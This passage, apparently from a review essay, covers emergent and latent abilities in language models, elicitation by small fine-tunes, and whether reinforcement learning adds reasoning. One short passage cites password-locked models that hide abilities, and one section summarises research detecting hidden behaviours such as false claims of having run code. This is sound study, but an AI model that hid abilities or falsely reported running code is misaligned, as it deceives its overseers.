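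These results connect emergence with latent ability, because some models failed when prompted and succeeded after tuning. Snell and colleagues leave open whether tuning brought out an ability those models already had or helped them acquire it. The answer may differ between tasks. A few hundred MMLU questions, spread over subjects from law to computer science, can't contain many of the facts needed to answer other MMLU questions, so a gain there probably draws on knowledge the model already had. GSM8K problems all require much the same skill, so practice on some of them could well teach a model to solve others.

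The same tuning achieved little in still weaker models. The researchers think it mostly taught them trivial patterns, such as which answers are common. (Always giving the most common answer in GSM8K's training set gets 2.6% right.) Those models seem to have lacked something that this amount of tuning could not provide.

The type of tuning also mattered. On MMLU, a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible LoRA, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning. A trained prefix of eight artificial tokens, similar to a soft prompt, did not move it, although it improved models already past the threshold. Using five worked examples instead of none did not move the threshold either. If the weak models had failed only because the task was unclear, the prefix should have helped. However, training was unstable with larger prefixes, so the method may have failed for technical reasons.

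### Forecasting from partial success

A forecast that reaches only four times the computation doesn't give much warning, given how quickly developers scale up. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models with about a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. But those forecasts covered tasks on which the smaller models already had some success, and forecasting is much harder when every existing model scores zero.

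One way to test whether a jump is real is to measure success more finely. Berti and colleagues describe PassUntil, a 2023 method that samples so many answers that it can detect even very rare successes. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts would score zero on an ordinary test, but if a slightly larger one is right five times in 10,000, researchers have a trend they can extrapolate. The method's developers tried it only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

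Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, evaluate models without sampling from them. They give a model a complete solution written by an expert and record the model's predictions for the next token at each point. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still give high probability to the crucial steps when it reads them. The researchers calculate 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the model's first choice matches the expert's token, with more weight on rare tokens.

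The tests covered 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. Strong language models wrote the expert solutions. A combination of the measures, fitted on four benchmarks, ranked the models on the other two with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was 0.36. No single measure did nearly as well as the combination, so a developer still needs some real test scores to find the right weights.

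Patel and colleagues made forecasts during training by extending trends from early checkpoints to models with 18 times the computation, with about half the error of existing methods. This supports part of Schaeffer and colleagues' view, since a finer measure can detect progress that doesn't appear in the final score, but it doesn't show that every ability grows this way. Patel and colleagues also cite Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that only a minority of the formulas proposed for forecasting test scores extrapolate reliably.

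### Why one training run jumps and another does not

Chance may also limit such forecasts. Developers usually train one large model of each size, from one set of random starting values. Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on counting and addition. Around the size where the ability appeared, the models split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The share of successful models grew smoothly with size.

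Suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. Average performance rises steadily with size. But if a researcher trains one model of each size, there is a 64% chance that the small one will fail and the large one will succeed, and the graph will then show a sudden jump somewhere between them. The jump in those particular models is real, but its position depends largely on chance.

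Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a more realistic test. They reset parts of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and retrained each 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. The models' MMLU results still formed separate groups when the researchers measured them with a continuous loss, so exact scoring had not created the groups.

This helps reconcile the jumps with a large survey by Sun and Wang (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues. Sun and Wang analysed scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and for 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump with size on any of them. If models acquire an ability at different points, their average score will rise gradually even if each model improves suddenly.

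Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what changes inside a model at that moment. They used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size came in ten versions with different random starting values.

In a copying task, the prompt gave a series of numbers and then repeated all but the last, which the model had to supply. At the two largest sizes, all ten versions of the model learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Versions of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous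 measure, so the objection that jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring doesn't apply here.

Changes in the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model takes information from for each token, caused the jump. A model can copy a sequence if one head attends to the previous token and another finds where the same token occurred before. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump and had these patterns afterwards.

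To test whether the patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues recorded them in the first checkpoint that could do the task. They then ran the previous checkpoint, which could not, and forced some of its heads to use the recorded patterns. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the gain. They got similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

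The earlier checkpoint therefore already had nearly everything else it needed. In that sense the ability was latent, but only for a short time. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the experiment brought the ability forward by less than 1% of training. The experiment also supplied the missing part by transplanting patterns from a model that had learned the task.

The researchers trained models on artificial puzzles and confirmed that finding the right pattern is the hard part. In one puzzle, each output bit depended on whether three particular bits out of 16 contained an odd number of ones. The model improved in sudden steps as it learned which bits mattered. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

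All of these experiments used simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues also measured each task with a single prompt, because a model learned different prompts for the same task at different times. Average performance over many prompts would rise more gradually than performance on any one prompt. So small skills can change suddenly even if scores on a broad exam improve smoothly.

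According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of threshold, in what models remember, by mixing invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, a model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The threshold appeared in the loss itself. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it for whatever lowers its average loss the most, so it doesn't store rare facts until it is large enough.

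On this account, the lowest frequency at which a model of size M learns a fact is proportional to M^−(α+1), where α describes how fast loss on web text falls with size. If α is 0.3, a model ten times larger can learn facts 20 times rarer. This could be one reason the smallest PaLM scored at chance on medical exams while the largest did well.

A high score may overstate how far an ability extends. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. On five kinds of grammar, the models generally reached 80% accuracy first on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and only later on the others. If the researchers had tested only familiar phrases, they would have concluded too early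 that the models had learned a rule. They had dropped a sixth kind of grammar because it showed no delay, so the pattern is not universal.

### How much of the dispute is about the word

Whether the evidence supports real jumps depends on the task. Exact-match scoring made some gradual improvements in arithmetic look sudden. But on MMLU, Du and colleagues, Snell and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all found thresholds or separate groups of models even when they used continuous measures. It is therefore no longer plausible that scoring explains every jump. Researchers don't know how common jumps that scoring can't explain are, because they have examined only a small share of the reported cases this closely.

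Other disagreements depend on what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models, so the label depends on the forecaster as well as the model. If Snell and colleagues' method worked reliably, MMLU would stop being an emergent task for anyone who used it, even though the models would be the same. Du and colleagues define emergence by loss instead of size, so a small model with enough training can also have an emergent ability.

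Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reject test scores as the criterion for emergence. They argue that in physics and biology, a property is emergent when a system reorganises so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, we can predict what a gas will do from its temperature and pressure, without describing each molecule. By this standard, a sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, similarly argues that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, because an ability is emergent when it arises from many simple units acting together.

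Nearly everything a language model does, including abilities that nobody found surprising, is emergent by Havlík's standard. Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. The attention patterns in Pythia are the kind of evidence they want, at least for copying a sequence. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' original list have never been tested against it.

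## How little training is enough to bring out an ability

If a change to a model is too small to contain an ability, and the ability appears anyway, the model must already have had most of it. Med-PaLM's gain from 40 written answers is one example. This argument depends on measuring the size of the change, which researchers have done by counting training examples, trainable parameters and bits of information.

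### A thousand examples

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples to make LIMA, which followed instructions well. They concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later tuning mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for it in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. That evidence includes work by Lin and colleagues, who got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt and no fine-tuning.

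Like that token comparison, LIMA is weak evidence about harder skills. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues tried a similar approach on reasoning, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning and answers. The resulting model, s1, came close to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in 2024. Some of its performance came from budget forcing, a technique that cuts the model's reasoning short or makes it continue, without changing any parameters.

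The reasoning in the examples came from Google's Gemini, a stronger model, so the examples may have taught the Qwen model methods it did not have. A later version, s1.1, gives this some support. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1.1 kept the same questions but replaced Gemini's reasoning with that of DeepSeek-R1, another strong reasoning model, and performed better. If the examples had only led the model to reason at length, the source of the reasoning should have mattered less. It is also misleading to count only the 1,000 examples as the data needed to produce the ability, because DeepSeek had used millions of samples to train R1.

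But 1,000 solutions can't cover most of the mathematics and science that such a model uses on new problems. Most likely, the model already had most of the component skills and learned from the examples how to combine them over a long solution. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how broadly one defines the ability.

One way around the objection is to train without supplying correct answers. The post *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a method in which the model labels the training questions itself. Its predictions from one round become the worked examples for the next, and its answers must be logically consistent with each other. With about 2,000 examples, repeated fine-tuning on these labels achieved 91–99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels. Since this method never gave the model correct answers, most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning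 can't have come from them either.

The result did not hold with about 30,000 examples, where correct labels helped more than the model's own labels. According to the post, this is probably because larger fine-tuning runs teach the model something new. If so, gains from 2,000 examples and gains from 30,000 on the same task can have different causes.

The quality of the examples matters as well as their number. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models and found that a few good demonstrations often restored them, but that tuning might be unreliable without good demonstrations.

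### Measuring the change in bits

Examples vary in length and content, and nobody can directly compare 1,000 examples with a prompt or a set of trained parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore convert all three to bits. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

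Here T is the task, δ is the required score, θ is the model's parameters and P is a program. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers build many programs and keep the shortest ones that reach δ. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and some contain the trained parameters of an adapter. The model compresses the prompts and examples, so text that it predicts well takes up little space.

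The programs can be very short. Before adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. A 545-byte (4,358-bit) program raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

To check whether the same methods could teach mathematics to any network, the researchers tried them on a version of Olmo3 7B whose parameters were still random. The best score they could get was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the trained base model, so the original training supplied something essential that the adaptation did not.

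But some gains required far more information. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) had already objected to the superficial alignment hypothesis because scores often keep rising as tuning continues. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model may need little information to reach a good score and much more to reach its best one.

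This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They set no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial, and say that no principled limit seems to exist. Their result is therefore a curve of score against program length, which is more informative than a yes or no. Olmo3 32B's gain at 4,358 bits is almost certainly elicitation, but at 6.2 gigabytes the program's length gives no reason to think so.

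A short program is also more convincing evidence of latent ability when the ability is broad. One sentence can define a cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so a model that then uses the cipher correctly may have learned a new rule, although it already needed to know the alphabet and how to count. Medical knowledge consists of many separate facts and has no such short description, so a small change is better evidence that the model already had it.

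### Training a handful of parameters

The number of trainable parameters limits how much a model can retain from tuning, however many examples it sees. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the researchers measured the share of the possible gain that a small change recovers:

(score after limited tuning − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

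Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters was enough to recover up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across task types, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters occupy 1,600 bits, but their useful capacity is probably lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters could hold 200 bits, enough to record the answers to 100 four-option questions. The estimate concerns whole models that learned facts, so it is only a rough guide to a small change in a model that already works. Still, a few hundred bits can't contain much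 general knowledge.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. An ordinary low-rank adapter needs millions of trainable numbers in a large model, even at its smallest setting. TinyLoRA changes each of the model's tables of numbers, W, to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the table and represent its strongest patterns. The small tables P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how strongly each random mixture of patterns applies. If every table in the model shares these numbers, training can adjust as few as one number in total.

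Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that exactly matched the correct one. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, the model scored 91% on GSM8K. They give its untrained score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table, which takes the figure from another study. The gain is therefore 15 points by the first figure and much smaller by the second. If the two untrained scores differ because of the prompt or the marking, that difference may also explain some of the 15-point gain.

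The harder tests are better evidence, because the model had more room to improve. The table gives percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, on the 2024 AIME (a difficult school mathematics competition), and on average across six tests that include both:

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
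| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training just 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. This is plausible because longer solutions help on mathematics problems, and a tendency to write more should take few bits to store.

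When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on written solutions instead, training 120 parameters gave a GSM8K score of 84%, compared with 95% from reinforcement learning. They attribute the gap to the extra material in written solutions, because fine-tuning pushes the model to reproduce wording and layout that don't affect whether the answer is right. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and that bit is only about success. An ability may therefore be latent even if a small amount of fine-tuning fails to bring it out.

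Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. The Qwen models had also already been instruction-tuned, so these results don't show how little training would be enough for a base model. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, which would be expected if they had more abilities to bring out.

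### Comparing against something the model does not do

Bringing out a behaviour by training only a few parameters is better evidence that the model already had it if training the same number fails to produce something else. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for hidden behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of one behaviour at a time, training only a random share of the parameters in a low-rank adapter.

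In an earlier study, a large automated search had found prompts that made one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claim to have run code it could not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's parameters, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level that training the whole adapter produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at 0%. The model learned all three behaviours when they trained the whole adapter, and none when they trained too few parameters.

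Gemma 3 27B sometimes produces text that expresses distress after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of the adapter was enough to make it do this about as much as full training did, but training it to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%. Gemma can write Greek, so the larger figure doesn't mean that it lacked the ability. As Kane and colleagues present it, the method distinguishes behaviours a model already tends towards from ones it does not.

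They have not measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. It also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so someone who doesn't know what to look for can't use it. But the comparisons support the general idea that the same amount of training has more effect when the model can already do part of what it is being trained to do.

### Excess description length

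Counting parameters gives only an upper limit on what a model learned, because many of them may store nothing useful. Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length (EDL), which uses prequential coding, to measure the useful information more directly.

Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's predictions. If the model gives an answer probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is the model's loss on that answer in bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical and later answers usually take fewer bits. At the end, Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him its parameters.

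Some of the bits Alice sent only recorded details of particular answers and won't help with new questions. To remove these, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the final model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on new questions.

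Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions with four options each. It starts by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and ends with a loss of 0.4 bits, equivalent to giving the right option a probability of 76%. If the loss drops to 0.4 bits after five examples and stays there, Alice sends 5 × 2 + 995 × 0.4 = 408 bits. Encoding 1,000 new answers with the final model would take 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 bits, so the EDL is 8 bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line over all 1,000 examples, it averages 1.2 bits, so Alice sends 1,200 bits and the EDL is 800 bits.

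The two models have the same loss as each other both before and after training. The first needed 8 bits to reach the final loss, which would be enough to choose one of 256 ways of reading the task. The second needed 100 times as many, which suggests that it was learning the material.

A single EDL figure can still mislead. Suppose the researchers stop training earlier and calculate the EDL each time:

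| Examples used | Sudden drop: EDL in bits | Per example | Steady fall: EDL in bits | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.008 | 800 | 0.8 |

At 100 examples, both models have an EDL of 8 bits, although the first has finished learning and the second has barely started. They differ in how EDL per example changes as the data set grows. It falls when the ability comes out quickly and rises when the model is still building it. Donoway and colleagues propose using these trends, along with the size of the EDL relative to the improvement, to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

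### What can raise or lower the figure

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to explain how EDL behaves. In one, the answers are random, so a model may memorise them but gets no better at new questions. With four options, 1,000 random answers take about 2,000 bits to send, and new random answers would take just as many bits each, so the EDL is close to zero. Random answers are therefore a useful check, since a clearly positive EDL means that the data contained something the model could generalise.

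Donoway and colleagues describe a case they call hypothesis collapse, in which one answer settles which rule applies. Suppose a learner thinks 1,024 rules are equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer B to a certain question. If the answer is B, the learner's ten bits of uncertainty about the rule disappear. Such a surprising answer is rare, however. The average information an answer gives about the rule cannot exceed the answer's own entropy (its average uncertainty in bits), because the mutual information between two quantities is never greater than the entropy of either. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly write that it can. The case still helps explain why a few examples can be enough, particularly when each answer is a long text that can carry many bits.

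Teaching looks more like collecting a full set of coupons. If a task requires 50 concepts and each example contains one at random, a learner needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until then, it fails on questions about the missing concepts. EDL per example rises as the learner gets close to having seen every concept, then falls because further examples mostly repeat concepts it has already learned.

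Learning the answer format can look like elicitation, because EDL per example falls once the model has learned the format, even if it hasn't begun to learn the skill. Scoring only the answer itself avoids this.

EDL also gives little weight to rare skills. A rule that saves one bit on 2% of questions lowers the average loss by only 0.02 bits, so a model could learn something new and important with almost no effect on the total. Someone testing for a dangerous skill would need to measure it on questions that require it.

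The EDL also depends on the training procedure. If a lower learning rate makes the sudden drop described earlier come after 50 examples instead of five, the EDL rises from 8 bits to 80, although the starting model is the same. Comparisons are therefore fair only if researchers keep the procedure the same or vary it deliberately. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet apply to the reinforcement learning that Morris and colleagues used.

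### Testing the theory on real models

*Bits That Count*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the 1-billion-parameter TinyStories-1B. Donoway and colleagues give some of the figures from these tests in their theoretical paper.

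As the data set grew, EDL per token fell steadily when the models already had the relevant ability, but rose at first when they had to learn it. When training elicited an existing ability, a few bits from a single example often produced a large share of a model's maximum performance. Shuffling the answers reduced the EDL to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

Those results alone might only mean that some tasks are easier than others. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, before training it on the target task. The target task then showed the pattern for elicitation instead of teaching, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves, they knew what the later training was bringing out.

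The study also measured when a small adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, compared with more than 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with 65,536 trainable parameters, that would be roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and more than 65,000 for teaching. The teaching figure is not far from Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of two bits of knowledge per parameter, so an adapter may run out of capacity when it has to store a lot of new material. Donoway and colleagues say that the reasons for the thresholds and their exact values are still open questions.

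### Facts that a model partly knows

Researchers can study latent knowledge one fact at a time. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) used codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. For example, the code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. A model can hardly work out such a code from the meaning of the term, so it needs to have seen the code.

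The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 800 terms. When the model always chose its most probable token, it got 22 codes right, or 2.8%. They then sampled 50 answers for each term and counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one sample was correct. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these successes, because the catalogue has 18,961 entries and even 50 guesses restricted to real codes would include the right one only about 0.3% of the time.

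They next fine-tuned the model on all 800 codes for up to 20 passes through the data, with five differently worded prompts for each code. The model learned 98.4% of the codes for which it had shown latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. Codes with latent knowledge took 2.9 passes on average, and the others took 11.4. Codes that had appeared in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 pass, compared with 3.4 for those that had appeared less often.

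Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of learning, multiplying its rate by about 2.7, even after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi accounted for how often each term and code appeared in medical papers and how many diseases the catalogue linked to the term. They included these measures because common codes might be both easier to learn and more likely to be latent. They did not look inside the model, but suggest that tuning needs to change less when the right code already has some probability than when the model must find it among many.

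The second group probably included some codes the model faintly knew, because a code with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample has a 61% chance of being missed in all 50. But the model probably didn't already know most of the codes it eventually learned in that group. Choosing one code out of 18,961 takes about 14 bits of information, so 800 unknown codes would take over 11,000 bits, even for a model that knew which codes were real. Yang (2026) likewise says in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that learning new knowledge from small collections of text after the original training is highly data-inefficient.

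In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, and tested it on other codes so that it could not succeed simply by memorising the training answers. Of the 379 test codes that it had got wrong before training, it answered 22 correctly at some point. Nearly all the improvement was among the roughly 40 codes for which it had latent knowledge. The training must therefore have made existing knowledge easier to retrieve, or occasionally produced a lucky answer.

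Tuning also made some known facts harder to retrieve. Of the 43 Gene Ontology codes the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. This was much less likely for codes in the training set, while latent knowledge made no clear difference. A wrong answer from a tuned model is therefore poor evidence that the base model never knew the fact.

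## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning made a Qwen model noticeably better at competition mathematics, so the model could probably already do most of what the problems required. Developers usually train all the parameters, often for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the results of that training are harder to interpret. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether such training gives models new reasoning abilities or only makes them succeed more often at problems they could already sometimes solve.

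### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, often 8 or 16. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure then calculates each solution's advantage,

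A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

and adjusts the parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, even in a step that was mistaken but happened not to affect the answer.

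If all 16 solutions are wrong, the average reward is zero and so is every advantage. The rewards then give the model nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G independent solutions contains both right and wrong answers is

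1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 15% for a problem the model solves 2% of the time, but only 0.08% for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. Under RLVR with a right-or-wrong reward, the model therefore learns almost nothing directly from problems it practically never solves, though it may still learn to solve them by practicing on easier ones.

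### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers often measure what a model can do with repeated attempts by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of about 99% on that problem. On an ordinary test with one attempt, it would seem almost unable to solve it.

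In practice, researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would all be wrong. If 2 of 10 samples are right, for example, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Using all ten samples makes the estimate less variable than drawing only three.

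When k is large, lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. A model that guesses the right answer 1% of the time has a pass@256 of about 92%, even if it can't solve the problem. Answers to the AIME, a school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right 0.1% of the time, but with 1,024 attempts it would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once.

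The score for a whole test is an average over its problems, so it also depends on how evenly a model's successes are spread across them. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% at every k, while one that solves every problem 2% of the time scores far lower at k = 1 and far higher at k = 256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses this to explain how training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@256, by making the model almost certain to solve some problems and almost certain to fail others.

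### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they used base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the RLVR versions were trained on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They tested the models from before and after RLVR on six sets of problems, with no worked examples in the prompts.

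The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, where most of their starting models were already instruction-tuned.

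The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct solutions more frequent without adding new reasoning, and narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

Their own training runs support the claim about frequency better than the claim about narrowing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. The percentages were:

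| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 more than doubled on both tests, while pass@256 barely changed. Yue and colleagues also tried five other training algorithms, and all six trained models stayed slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500 even at k = 256, so their summary that base models consistently overtake trained ones is too strong. The narrowing was clearer after longer training, when pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell by more than five points.

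Less varied output explains part of the narrowing. When the researchers made a trained model sample more randomly, to match the variety of the base model's output, its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's.

### Checking for luck and memorised answers

To check whether the base models had succeeded by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23.

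The researchers first removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to five of six (excluding one unclear case) and the trained model to four of six. Luck therefore seems to have helped both models about equally, though the AIME sample is very small.

The check may also have been lenient. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Its final method is sound, but it reaches the right answer, 73, only because the two mistakes happen to cancel out.

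This objection applies less to the programming results, because a program has to pass every test case. One programming test used problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, so the models are less likely to have memorised the solutions. Memorised solutions could have helped the base models on the older mathematics problems.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. For two AIME problems, their average probability per token was about the same as that of the base model's more typical solutions. But this average can barely reflect a crucial step that the base model rarely takes. If one token in a 600-token solution has a probability of 0.1%, it adds only about 0.01 to the average loss, yet the base model would produce that token just once in a thousand attempts.

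Distillation (fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's outputs) gave a different result. A Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. The result also fits the earlier evidence from s1, in which 1,000 reasoning samples from a stronger model may have taught the student some new methods.

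### Similar gains from better sampling

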